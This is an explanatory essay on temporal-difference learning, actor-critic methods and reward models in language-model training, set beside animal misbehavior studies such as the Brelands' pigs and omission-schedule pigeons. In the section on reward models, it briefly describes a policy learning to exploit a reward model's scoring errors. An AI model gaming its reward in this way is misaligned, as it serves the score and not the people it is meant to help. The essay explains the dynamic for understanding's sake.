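# What misbehavior in conditioned animals suggests about AI systems trained by learned critics

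## How animals and AI systems learn from predictions of reward

Conditioning is learning in which an animal's behavior changes because of what follows a signal or an action. Psychologists have studied it since the late nineteenth century, usually with food as the reward. Computer scientists later drew on their findings to build reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions and adjusts its choices to collect more reward. Both animals and these programs depend heavily on predictions. A rat that hears a tone before every meal begins to respond to the tone, and a chess program can learn that a position is promising without playing the game to its end.

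Learning from predictions of reward saves time, but it also causes failures that learning from outcomes alone would not. Trained animals sometimes fixate on objects that signal food, or revert to innate foraging habits, and lose food as a result. Many AI systems learn from the predictions of a learned critic, a function trained to predict reward or approval. Some of these systems' failures resemble the animals'. Whether the resemblance is more than superficial depends on how each learner uses the predictions.

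### Pavlovian and instrumental conditioning

In Pavlovian conditioning, a signal comes before a reward, and the reward arrives whatever the animal does. Ivan Pavlov gave dogs food after a neutral signal, and in time the dogs salivated at the signal alone. In instrumental conditioning, the reward depends on what the animal does. Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that they could open by pulling a cord or pushing a pole. Over repeated trials, the cats made fewer useless movements and escaped faster. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces modern learning theory largely to these two bodies of work.

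The two procedures also tend to produce different kinds of behavior. Pressing a lever is an arbitrary act that a rat learns because it is rewarded. Salivation is a Pavlovian response, which the signal triggers whether or not it helps the animal get food. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, describe such responses as automatic products of anticipating a reward and note that they can compete with the actions an animal has learned to choose. Pavlov's experiment does not reveal this competition, because the dog loses nothing by salivating. It can be seen when the automatic response prevents the animal from getting food, as with pigeons that keep pecking a lit key even though each peck cancels the meal.

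### The prediction error

Leon Kamin's experiments with rats in the 1960s showed that, contrary to an early assumption, an animal may not connect a signal with a reward even when the two occur close together in time. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) illustrates this effect, called blocking, with a light and a sound. A rat first learns that food follows the light. The experimenter then presents the light and the sound together, again followed by food. Although the sound now precedes food as reliably as the light does, the rat's later behavior indicates that it has not learned to expect food from the sound. The light already fully predicted the food, so the rat had nothing left to learn. If the experimenter changes the amount of food when adding the sound, learning can resume.

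Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put this into a formula in 1972: a signal gains strength in proportion to the gap between the reward that arrives and the reward that all the signals present already predicted. Their rule treats each trial as a single event and has no clock inside it. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended it to learning from moment to moment, under the name of temporal-difference learning. The quantity that the learner estimates is now a value, the total future reward that it can expect from its present situation:

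V(t) = expected r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A value function gives this estimate for any situation.

Checking such a prediction directly would mean waiting for all the future reward to come in, and remembering meanwhile which predictions were at stake. As Schultz and colleagues explain, the definition of value itself offers a shortcut. If the estimates are right, the value of the present situation equals the reward on this step plus the discounted value of the next situation. Any mismatch is available one step later, and can stand in for the error that the learner would otherwise have had to wait for:

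error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

The learner then moves V(now) by a fraction of the error. That fraction is the learning rate.

Suppose a light comes on without warning, food worth 1 follows, and the trial ends. The learning rate is 0.1 and there is no discounting (γ = 1). On the first trial the light has no value, so the error at the food is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the light's value rises to 0.1. On the second trial the error is 0.9 and the value rises to 0.19. Each trial closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the light's value and the food's, so after n trials the light is worth 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

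| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error at the food | Value of the light afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| 11 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.69 |

After ten trials the light's value is about 0.65, and the food produces an error of only about 0.35. The rest of the surprise now comes earlier, when the light turns on. If the experimenter now withholds the food, the error is 0 + 0 − 0.65 = −0.65, and the light loses value. The same arithmetic explains blocking. Once the light's value reaches 1, the food produces no error, so a sound added at that stage gains no value.

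Suppose instead that after the ten trials the experimenter plays a tone before the light and gives no food. On the step from tone to light the reward is 0, but the light is worth 0.65, so the error is 0.65 and the tone gains 0.065. The tone has become slightly valuable although the animal has never eaten after it. Psychologists have long observed this in animals and call it second-order conditioning. On the same trial the light loses 0.065 of its value because no food follows it.

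The learner in that trial receives two kinds of feedback. The missing food is experienced feedback, an outcome the learner has observed (here, a reward of zero). The light's value of 0.65, which trained the tone, is predicted feedback, an estimate used for training before the outcome arrives or in place of it. The preprint *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* identifies the method's strength as this ability to learn from internal estimates when no reward comes. Learning this way also means that a wrong estimate can spread to other estimates.

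### Actor and critic

A value function predicts reward but doesn't select actions. A learner selects them using a policy, which is a rule that assigns actions to situations. An actor-critic learner stores the value function and the policy separately. *Tamping Ramping*, a paper on models of dopamine, explains that the policy is called the actor because it selects the actions, and the value function is called the critic because it supplies the prediction error as a critique of them.

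Dayan's *Motivated Reinforcement Learning* describes how the same error is used both to correct the critic's prediction for the present situation and to evaluate the action just taken. Suppose a situation is worth 0.5 on average, and one action leads, with no immediate reward, to a situation worth 0.9. Without discounting, the error is +0.4. This raises the critic's estimate for the starting situation and makes the actor more likely to repeat the action, which was better than the average one there.

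This division between critic and actor looks like the one between Pavlovian and instrumental conditioning. *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain mediate learning* explicitly draws this parallel, with the critic learning what situations are worth regardless of what the animal does in them and the actor learning about actions. Daw and colleagues place the critic roughly in the ventral part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, and the actor in the dorsal part.

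The parallel is imperfect, though, in a way that matters for the animal cases. In the textbook arrangement, the critic influences behavior only by training the actor, but in animals, value seems to affect behavior more directly. *Safety out of control*, a paper on dopamine and defensive behavior, treats learned values as the predictions that underlie Pavlovian responses, so a signal's value can itself cause approach or salivation. Dayan gives another example that the standard model does not cover. A rat working for one reward works faster when a signal for a different reward appears, even though the signal carries no information about the action the rat is performing.

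Stored values also summarize past experience, so when the world or the animal's needs change, they stay the same until new experience revises them. To test this, experimenters train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unattractive by feeding the rat until it is full or by pairing the food with illness. They then let the rat press the lever without delivering any food. After moderate training the rat presses less, but after extensive training it often keeps pressing for food it no longer wants. Daw and colleagues attribute the persistent pressing to stored values, and the quick adjustment to a different method, in which the animal uses a model of what leads to what to predict the results of its actions. Animals seem to have both methods, while a simple actor-critic has only stored values.

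### Dopamine as a prediction error

The best-known evidence that brains compute something like this error comes from recordings that Schultz and colleagues reviewed. Monkeys learned to touch a lever when a small light came on, and received a drop of fruit juice for it. Before training, most of the neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, the burst came at the light, and the juice no longer produced one. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell below its resting rate when the juice should have come, more than a second after the light and with nothing else to mark the time. These are the three patterns in the worked example: an error at the food, then an error at the light, then a negative error when the food fails to arrive. Between 55 and 80 percent of the recorded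 dopamine neurons showed such responses.

Recordings alone cannot show that the dopamine signal causes learning. Optogenetics, which lets experimenters switch chosen neurons on or off with light, has provided stronger evidence. Dudhabhate and Costa describe an experiment in which Steinberg and coworkers stimulated rats' dopamine neurons during a blocking procedure, and the rats learned about an added cue they would normally have ignored. In other experiments, silencing the neurons had the same effect as a negative prediction error. The basic pattern also holds in people. Sands, Batten and colleagues measured dopamine in the lining of the nose while healthy volunteers learned to expect drinks or money, and found that the peaks moved from the rewards to the cues that predicted them (*Dynamics of dopamine transients in human olfactory epithelium during reward learning*, 2026).

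*Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) describes mouse experiments from Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard that point to a candidate brain circuit for this calculation. Stimulating one class of neurons in the striatum produced a burst in the dopamine neurons followed by a delayed inhibition, even in mice that had learned nothing yet. The circuit therefore subtracts what has just happened from what is happening now, which is roughly the V(next) − V(now) part of the formula.

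Researchers dispute how far the temporal-difference account holds. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained mice to expect sugar water after a tone, with either 60 or 600 seconds between trials. The mice needed about 94 trials to learn with the short gaps and about 9 with the long ones, so both groups took about the same total time. In the usual temporal-difference models, the learning rate is a free parameter, and the models don't explain this pattern. Burke and colleagues prefer a retrospective model, in which a reward prompts the animal to look back for what preceded it.

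Another disagreement is about rewards that arrive without a signal. Unsignaled extra rewards weaken what mice have learned about a cue more than extra rewards signaled by a second cue do. The commentary *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025) argues that such findings support the prediction-error account. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* calls that reading premature, since mice may come to treat two cues for the same reward as one. Dudhabhate and Costa add that dopamine takes part in learning without any reward, and think the field may be moving toward a new theory.

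The comparison with AI requires only that signals of reward acquire their own influence on what animals do and learn. The behavioral experiments support this whichever account of dopamine is correct, so much of the debate about dopamine can stay unresolved here.

### Three uses of a critic

Policy training in an artificial learner can use the critic's prediction as a baseline, as part of the learning target, or as a replacement for reward. A mistaken prediction has quite different consequences in each case.

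A baseline is a number subtracted from the observed reward. The simplest way to train a policy is to let it act, observe the reward R, and change the policy's parameters by R × ∇log π(a), where π(a) is the probability of the action taken and ∇ denotes the direction of change in the parameters that increases a quantity fastest. Actions with high reward become more likely. The trouble is noise, because R varies for many reasons unconnected with the action. Using R − b instead, where b is the critic's estimate for the situation, rewards only what was better than expected. The subtraction has no effect on the average update, since the subtracted term, averaged over the actions the policy might take, is

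Σ π(a) · b · ∇log π(a) = b · Σ ∇π(a) = b · ∇(Σ π(a)) = b · ∇1 = 0

The first step holds because π(a) · ∇log π(a) equals ∇π(a), and the last holds because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. The only condition is that b does not depend on the action taken.

The result holds however bad the baseline is. Suppose a policy chooses equally often between action A, which gives a reward of 1, and action B, which gives 0. It has one parameter, which makes A more likely as it increases, and ∇log π is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. With no baseline, the update is 0.5 after A and 0 after B, an average of 0.25. With a baseline of 0.5, the correct value, the update is 0.25 after either action. With a baseline of 10, it is −4.5 after A and +5 after B, and the average is still 0.25. A poor critic in this role makes training slow and erratic, but the average update still favors the action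 with the higher reward.

That protection disappears when the prediction becomes part of the learning target, as V(next) does in the temporal-difference error. The standard term for updating estimates from other estimates is bootstrapping (Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths, 2020, *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology*). For example, a program might be able to take a sure reward of 0.5 or move on to a situation that the critic values at 0.9 but that actually yields 0.2. Training will favor moving on, because the inflated estimate counts toward the score of the action that leads there.

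Experience can correct an overestimate. Each time the program arrives and collects 0.2, the estimate falls, and with a learning rate of 0.1 it drops below 0.5 after nine visits. An underestimate can last much longer. If the critic values a good situation at 0.2, the policy learns to avoid it, and once the program stops going there, it collects no evidence that the estimate was too low. How long bootstrapping biases learning therefore depends on whether the learner keeps encountering the outcomes that would correct the estimate.

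When the prediction replaces reward altogether, the critic is a reward model, a function usually trained on human judgments, and the policy receives its score as reward. Suppose the reward model scores an answer at 0.9, but the answer is worth only 0.2 to the person who asked. The policy receives 0.9 every time it produces that answer. The 0.2 never enters its training, so repeating the answer does not lower the score, and further training can lead the policy to exploit the error. People can collect new judgments and retrain the reward model, but that correction has to come from outside the policy's training. Adding a baseline does not help, because the baseline estimates the reward model's score, including its errors.

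### Where language models meet a critic

Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. This stage needs no reward or critic because the text itself contains the right continuation, and it teaches the model to write many kinds of text before it receives any reward. In training from human feedback, people then compare pairs of the model's responses, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. The reward model scores each response, and the difference between two scores usually determines the predicted probability that people will prefer one to the other. A response that scores 1 point higher is predicted to be preferred about 73 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model toward responses with high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model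 it started as.

In that procedure the reward model replaces reward, and a second critic is often used alongside it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, requires four models at once: the policy, a fixed reference copy, the reward model and a value function. The value function is the second critic, and in effect it predicts the reward model's prediction. It serves as a baseline, and in common versions of PPO its estimates for later parts of the response also enter the learning target, to a degree that the developers set.

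Several newer methods drop the value function, chiefly to save memory and computation. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now common in training for mathematical reasoning, samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. A related method, RLOO, compares each response's score with the average of the others, so the baseline meets the requirement that it not depend on the action being evaluated. Neither method needs a learned baseline or a bootstrapped target. However, Liu and colleagues also cite VAPO, a later variant of PPO that restores a carefully trained value function for long chains of reasoning.

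Training without a value function can still involve a reward model. Whether a language model learns from experienced or predicted feedback depends mainly on where its score comes from. A fixed program can check whether code passes a set of tests or whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches a known solution. A model trained with GRPO on such checks learns from observed outcomes and has no learned critic. No such check exists for an essay or a piece of advice, so a reward model still supplies the score.

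Some reward models score each step of an argument rather than the finished answer. Liu and colleagues note that developers train some of these models to judge whether a step is correct, and others to estimate how likely the step is to lead to a correct answer. That likelihood is a value in the sense defined earlier, so a training run that uses it as reward is using a value function as a reward model.

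It is harder to tell which of the three uses of a critic, if any, each animal failure corresponds to. A pigeon or rat in an experiment always has experienced feedback, because it either eats real food or goes without, yet some animals keep losing food for hundreds of trials. A bootstrapped value that experience has not yet corrected might explain part of this. Some of it may also come from responses that value triggers directly, which have no counterpart among the three uses.

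## Pigs and raccoons that stopped delivering coins

Keller and Marian Breland were former graduate students of B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who developed operant conditioning (his term for instrumental learning). In 1947 they opened Animal Behavior Enterprises, a company that used his methods to train animals for zoos, department stores, trade shows and television commercials. By the time they published *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961), they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, including reindeer, cockatoos and whales. Much of this work had succeeded commercially. The paper describes animals that learned a task, performed it for food, and then began to do something else that delayed the food or lost it.

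### What the animals did

The Brelands wanted a raccoon to put money in a piggy bank for a display. They first rewarded it for picking up a single coin, which it learned easily. When they required it to drop the coin into a metal box, it rubbed the coin against the inside, pulled it back out and clutched it for several seconds before letting go and getting its food. Once they required two coins, it spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse with time even though it brought no food, and the Brelands gave up the display.

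In a similar task, pigs carried large wooden coins several feet to a bank, and usually had to deposit four or five for one food reward. At first a pig ran back and forth and delivered each coin quickly, but over weeks or months it slowed down. It still ran eagerly to fetch a coin, but on the way back it dropped the coin, rooted at it (pushed it along the ground with its snout), tossed it in the air and rooted at it again. Eventually a pig needed about 10 minutes to move four coins some 6 feet, and did not earn enough food for the day. The same thing happened with one pig after another.

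In another exhibit, a chicken pulled a rubber loop to release a plastic capsule with a toy inside. The capsule rolled down a short slide, the chicken knocked it off the end to the customer with a peck or two, and a feeder delivered food. Most chickens learned this quickly, but about 20 percent failed. After delivering a few capsules, they began to grab them, drag them back into the cage and pound them on the floor. This earned no food, yet some chickens pulled in more than half of their capsules. The Brelands began training with stationary capsules, and the chickens almost never grabbed them until the capsules rolled.

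Other chickens played a form of baseball. The chicken pulled a loop to swing a small bat, and if the ball reached the back fence, food arrived at the far end of the cage. The cage kept the bird away from the ball. When the Brelands removed the cage to take photographs, well-trained chickens jumped onto the field and chased the ball, pecking it in every direction, although they had never been able to reach a ball before and chasing it had never brought them food. They kept at it so persistently that the Brelands had to put the cage back.

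The paper briefly mentions other failures. Porpoises and whales swallowed the balls and inner tubes they were supposed to handle, and some cats would not leave the feeder. A chicken also scratched at a platform while it waited for food, but this may have been superstitious behavior, as the Brelands acknowledged.

Any explanation of the main cases has to account for why the trouble began after the animals had learned the task and been fed for doing it. It also has to explain why the behavior persisted or grew without earning anything, and why, as the Brelands observed, hunger made it worse. They had suspected that the pigs were not hungry enough, but when they made the pigs much hungrier, the rooting continued to increase.

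The evidence for these features is uneven. The capsule chickens are a clearer case of unrewarded behavior than the pigs, because a capsule inside the cage never produced food, whereas a pig that rooted its coins along eventually got fed. That delayed food could have strengthened the rooting. The claim about hunger rests mainly on the pigs. They were already rooting more before the Brelands made them hungrier, and the paper describes no comparison group of pigs on normal rations. Slow pigs also earned less food, so the rooting could have caused some of their hunger.

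### Instinctive drift

The Brelands noticed that the intruding behavior resembled the way each species gets its food in nature. Raccoons rub and wash their prey, which can remove the shell of a crayfish. Pigs root for food, and chickens hammer at seed pods and insects. The Brelands concluded that when an animal has a strong instinctive behavior similar to the trained response, continued training will carry it toward the instinctive behavior, even if this delays or prevents the reward. They called this instinctive drift. The animals were also working harder and getting food later, contrary to the "law of least effort," which holds that animals settle on the easiest way to a reward.

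Breland and Breland blamed their surprise on three of behaviorism's tacit assumptions: that an animal comes to the laboratory as a blank slate, that differences between species are unimportant, and that any response can become attached to any stimulus about equally well. After 14 years of training animals, they concluded that nobody could adequately predict or control a species' behavior without knowing its instincts, evolutionary history and way of life.

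Instinctive drift predicts which behavior will intrude, but not when or why. It doesn't explain why the pigs took weeks to start misbehaving, or why a rolling capsule caused trouble but a stationary one generally didn't. "Drift" is also an odd description of what the baseball chickens did. They chased the ball as soon as they could reach it, so practice could not have gradually changed a trained response to the ball into an instinctive one.

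### The coin as a signal for food

A later explanation is that the coin came to signal food, as Pavlov's signals did, because food followed each time a pig delivered its coins. According to an account from St. Bonaventure University, pigs root the coin because they root their food and associate the coin with food. On this explanation, the rooting is a Pavlovian response and can continue without reward as long as the pig makes that association.

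This would explain why the trouble came after success. In the value function, each rewarded delivery raises the coin's value, so by rewarding the right action the trainer also strengthens the response that will interfere with it. Hunger could strengthen both the pig's interest in food and its reaction to the signal. The explanation also fits the baseball chickens. The moving ball preceded food whenever a hit succeeded, so it could become a signal while the cage kept the birds from pecking it.

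This explanation also has a difficulty, because rooting delays the food, which should lower the coin's value and so weaken the rooting. Whether the animal then goes back to delivering coins depends on how strongly the Pavlovian response competes with the trained action. Researchers later modeled this competition formally for pigeons.

Robert Boakes and colleagues studied the problem in the laboratory in 1978, using rats that carried ball bearings as tokens and exchanged them for food or water. According to the Behaviorist Book Club's *A study of misbehavior*, a summary of their work, the rats took longer to deliver tokens for food than for water, and longer with nylon tokens than with metal ones. If the rats had only found the bearings awkward to carry, the type of reward should have made little difference. The summary attributes the delay to food competing for the rats' attention, but that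 alone would not explain why the material mattered. The rats might have been slower with nylon because it prompted more chewing or handling, although the summary does not report a direct test of this.

In 1982 William Timberlake, Glenda Wahl and Deborah King rolled a ball bearing past rats before food arrived. Arnet's intellectual biography, *William Timberlake*, describes how the rats chased the bearing like prey, caught it, and then investigated, manipulated and chewed it. *Feeding ecology and laboratory predatory behavior toward live and artificial moving prey* (Timberlake and Washburne, 1989) indicates that pairing the bearing with food was enough to increase this behavior in rats. The rats did not have to touch the bearing to be fed, so reward for touching it cannot be the whole explanation.

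Timberlake and Washburne cite an experiment by Timberlake and Melcer in which an earlier poisoning stopped rats from eating but not from attacking the bearing. The responses that a signal draws out may therefore depend only partly on whether the animal still wants to eat.

Timberlake and his coauthors called their explanation "appetitive structure." It combines the instincts the Brelands described with Pavlovian learning. Training makes an object a signal for food, and the object's resemblance to natural cues determines which part of the species' food-getting behavior it triggers. A rolling bearing is small and moves like an insect, so a rat chases it. This may also explain why chickens began to grab capsules only when the capsules rolled, even though stationary ones had also preceded food.

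An earlier experiment had shown that animals do not simply treat a signal for food as if it were food. As Arnet recounts, Timberlake and Douglas Grant used a live rat on a platform as the signal in 1975. The other rats approached and sniffed it, as rats do with one another around food. If they had treated it as food, they should have gnawed or bitten it, and the experimenters stood by to intervene in case they did.

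### Seven species and a rolling ball

If the form of the response comes from an inherited way of feeding, species with different diets should react differently to the same object. Timberlake and Washburne tested this with seven rodent species, which they ranked from most to least carnivorous using field reports. They first dropped a cricket into the cage of each of six animals per species. All six grasshopper mice, the most carnivorous species, killed their crickets and began eating after 9 seconds on average. None of the cotton rats, ranked last, killed theirs within 10 minutes.

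Four other animals of each species then saw ten ball bearings a day. For 10 days, food arrived as each bearing left the box, whatever the animal did. For the next 12 days, food came only if the animal touched the bearing with its nose, mouth or paws. For the final 14 days, the bearings came without food. The table gives the percentage of crickets killed and, for the last three days of each phase, the average percentage of trials on which the animals touched the bearing.

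| Species, most to least carnivorous | Crickets killed | Touched bearing: food came regardless | Touched bearing: touch required | Touched bearing: no food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasshopper mouse | 100 | 7.5 | 37.5 | 35.0 |
| California mouse | 100 | 10.0 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| Deer mouse | 83 | 12.5 | 57.5 | 42.5 |
| White-footed mouse | 83 | 7.5 | 42.5 | 52.5 |
| Mongolian gerbil | 33 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
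| Egyptian spiny mouse | 33 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| Cotton rat | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Pairing the bearing with food did not consistently increase contact with it, as it had with rats. In six of the seven species, the animals went to the food tray while the bearing was still rolling on more than half of the trials, so they had learned that it signaled food. A signal for food therefore does not always draw an animal away from the place where the food will arrive. Timberlake and Washburne suggest that the bearings may have come too close together, or been too large and heavy, for the animals to treat them as prey without a further incentive.

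The four more carnivorous species touched the bearing much more once touching it earned food. The experimenters were rewarding touching, so this increase is not misbehavior, and the way the animals touched the bearing is more informative. A nudge with the nose was enough, but these species often used their mouths, while the other three did not in the days measured. California mice struck both crickets and bearings with their front paws, and deer mice approached both with squinted eyes and wrinkled noses. The animals tested with bearings had grown up in the laboratory without experience of moving prey, so they had not learned these movements by hunting.

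The last phase comes closer to what the Brelands saw. After two weeks without food, the four more carnivorous species still touched the bearing on 35 to 53 percent of trials, but now had their heads in the food tray on only 5 to 15 percent. Touching had earned food earlier, so some of this persistence may be a learned action that was slow to fade. The averages are rough because there were only four animals per species. The cotton rats' zeros may reflect fear more than diet, because they hardly moved once crickets or bearings appeared.

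Together, the experiments suggest that how an animal acts toward a signal depends partly on behaviors it had before training. A simple actor-critic has no such behaviors, but a language model acquires some in pretraining and sometimes returns to them after fine-tuning.

### How behaviorists replied

Many biologists, anthropologists and psychologists interested in species differences welcomed the Brelands' paper, but behaviorists were less pleased. In a 2001 interview published by CattleDog Publishing, Marian Breland recalled that many behaviorists, including Skinner at first, thought she and her husband were abandoning operant conditioning. She said this was a misunderstanding, and that they had only wanted people to look at what other animals do. It is easy to see why behaviorists misunderstood, because although the paper says that conditioning had worked as a practical technology, it also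 calls the failures "a clear and utter failure of conditioning theory."

In his 1969 book *Contingencies of Reinforcement*, Skinner answered that no reputable student of animal behavior had ever held the three assumptions (the B. F. Skinner Foundation reproduces the passage). He accepted that behavior could be innate but objected to treating "instinct" as an inner cause, as *Skinner's Behaviorism and the Nature-Nurture Dichotomy* (Midgley and Morris, 1997) explains. He thought natural selection accounted for innate behavior much as reinforcement accounted for learned behavior.

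His objection to instinct has some force. Saying that a pig roots a coin because it has a rooting instinct does not explain why the coin sets off the rooting, or why it does so only after weeks of good performance. His denial that anyone held the assumptions is less convincing. The Brelands had called them tacit, so it was not enough to reply that no serious researcher had defended them. The Brelands were also trained in Skinner's methods, and nothing in that background had prepared them for the results.

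Timberlake later suggested, as Arnet reports, that researchers could know about species differences and still leave them out of their theories because they had built that knowledge into their equipment. Nobody expected pigeons to press bars or rats to peck keys, and experiments ran smoothly partly because the apparatus suited the animal. The Brelands trained many more species with many more objects, so they had more chances to find combinations that did not work.

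### How far to trust the trainers' report

The Brelands' paper is a four-page account by professional trainers, with few measurements. They describe one raccoon, do not report how many pigs developed the problem, and give the 20 percent failure rate without the number of chickens. They chose their examples "more or less at random" from a larger collection of failures, so the paper can't show how common misbehavior was across their 6,000 animals. They also declined to discuss how the problems might be overcome, so it is unclear how persistent the behavior was under other training arrangements.

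Still, there are good reasons to believe the behavior occurred. The Brelands made their living from reliable performances, so they had a strong incentive to prevent it. Anyone could also see, without statistics, whether a pig was carrying a coin or throwing it in the air, and a surviving film shows one of their pigs rooting during a trained task. The laboratory work independently supports the idea that objects associated with food can trigger food-handling. It gives less support to the pigs' slow decline, because Timberlake and Washburne's animals spent only 12 days earning food by touching the bearing, while the pigs usually took weeks or months to start misbehaving.

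## Pigeons that peck even when pecking cancels their food

A pig that rooted its coins toward the bank still got fed, so the late food may have rewarded the rooting. A few years after the Brelands' paper, laboratory researchers found a way to rule this out with an omission schedule, which cancels the food on any trial in which the animal makes the response. Its inventor, Sheffield, wanted to know whether food was rewarding dogs for salivating, so he withheld it whenever a dog salivated at the signal. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (Lewon and Domjan, 2026) recounts that a dog named Vicki kept salivating through 800 such trials.

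Salivation looks like a reflex, so perhaps reward never had much control over it. Pecking was a harder test, because researchers in Skinner's tradition treated a pigeon's peck at a lighted disc, or key, as a standard example of instrumental learning.

### Autoshaping

Before most pecking experiments, experimenters had to teach each pigeon to peck by rewarding closer and closer approximations. In 1968 Brown and Jenkins skipped this step. They lit the key and then delivered grain to a feeder below it, whether or not the bird had pecked. Lewon and Domjan report that 68 of the 70 pigeons pecked the key within 160 trials, and that most first did so between trials 20 and 40. Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006) write in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* that this procedure, called autoshaping, produces reliable pecking sooner than feeding the birds only when they peck.

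If a pigeon happened to peck just before the grain arrived, the grain might have led it to peck more, even though the grain would have come anyway. That can't explain a bird's first peck, so Brown and Jenkins concentrated on when first pecks occurred. Pigeons that got the grain before the light, or the light and grain at unrelated times, did not peck reliably. But coincidence might still explain the later pecks, since grain had followed many of them.

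### Pecking under the omission schedule

Williams and Williams removed that doubt in 1969. They lit the key for 6 seconds and then gave grain, but a peck turned off the light and cancelled the grain. Ten of their 13 pigeons worked under this rule from the first trial. All ten began to peck, and nine kept pecking. The other three, which had pecked for food beforehand, pecked slightly less once the rule changed but continued for more than 1,000 trials. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi point out in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (2014) that only one bird collected more than 90 percent of the available food.

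In a further experiment, Williams and Williams lit a second key along with the first, and pecks at the second key had no effect. The birds came to favor this harmless key, and when the experimenters swapped the two keys' roles without warning, the birds soon switched too. They could apparently change where they pecked more easily than whether they pecked. They may not have understood the rule, because the harmless key was also the better signal of food. Food always followed when a bird went to that key, and only sometimes when it went to the other.

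*The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance* describes another experiment, which tested whether the rule itself had an effect. Pigeons saw a red key on trials when pecking cancelled the food and a white key on trials when pecking made no difference. The rule affected the birds' behavior but did not stop the pecking. Schwartz and Williams (1972) offered a possible reason in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*. They found that reward affected longer pecks but not very brief ones, which included the birds' earliest pecks. They proposed that the brief pecks come from the pigeon's normal way of feeding. If so, an omission schedule could suppress the longer pecks and leave the brief ones.

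An adult pigeon has pecked at grain many times, so its response to the key might still be a habit learned at meals. Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, tested this by force-feeding chicks from hatching, so that they never approached or pecked at food or water. Under an omission schedule, the chicks still approached a lit key that signaled food and made feeding movements at it. They made drinking movements at a key that signaled water, and did neither when the key signaled sand. The chicks had to learn what the key predicted, but they could not have learned these responses from meals.

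### How strongly the pecking persists

Barry Schwartz tested another possible hidden source of reward. On trials without a peck, the key light went out just as the grain arrived, so the light going out might have become rewarding in itself, and a peck also turned it off. In *The role of positive conditioned reinforcement in the maintenance of keypecking* (1972), Schwartz left the key lit while the birds ate, so that the light going out marked the end of the meal. Two pigeons could still turn off the light by pecking, and they pecked on 47 and 50 percent of trials. For two others, the light stayed on for its full 6 seconds whatever they did, and they pecked on 65 and 66 percent. All four pigeons pecked on a larger share of trials than 10 of the 13 birds in the Williams experiment.

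Pigeons can therefore persist in pecking even when their pecks don't turn off the light. But turning off the light may contribute to the pecking in some birds, because in another experiment three of four pigeons stopped pecking once their pecks no longer turned off the light immediately.

A more serious challenge came from Sanabria and colleagues in *Negative automaintenance omission training is effective* (2006). They put 12 pigeons on an omission schedule for 17 to 27 sessions. Before that, some of the birds had about 15 sessions in which food followed the light whether or not they pecked, some had around 200, and others were rewarded for pecking. In every group the omission schedule nearly eliminated pecking, which fell to an average of 1.3 pecks per minute.

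The light in this later study stayed on after a peck, but that difference in procedure alone is unlikely to explain the result, because Schwartz's two most persistent birds also had a light that stayed on. Lesaint and colleagues suggest that the pigeons themselves differed. They simulated both studies with one model, changing mainly how much weight each bird gave to the attraction of the key. Simulated birds kept pecking when this weight was high and soon stopped when it was low. The weights were tuned by hand to reproduce the results, so the simulations show only that individual differences could explain the conflict. It would also be quite a coincidence if nearly all the birds in one study were of one kind and all those in the other were of the opposite kind, unless breeding, housing or earlier training had made them so.

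In all the experiments, pigeons started to peck a key that signaled food even when no peck had ever been rewarded. How long they continued varied a great deal between birds and perhaps between laboratories.

### Chicks that had to walk away from food

Wayne Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, made approaching food self-defeating in a different way. He placed hungry young chicks one at a time in a straight alley with a familiar food cup. A tracking device moved the cup in the same direction as the chick and twice as far, so the gap grew by 10 centimeters when the chick walked 10 centimeters toward the cup and shrank by 10 when it walked the same distance away. For the control chicks, the cup moved only half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking toward it, though they had to walk farther than usual.

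Each of the 40 chicks had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the food in each trial. The cup moved for all the chicks, and for half of them the surrounding walls moved too.

| What moved | Successful trials when walking away was required (%) | Successful trials when walking toward the cup worked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cup only | 35 | 99 |
| Cup and surrounding walls | 22 | 94 |

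When Hershberger switched off the device at the end, all four groups succeeded on at least 96 percent of trials. The chicks could walk and wanted the food, but most of them had kept chasing it away while the device was on.

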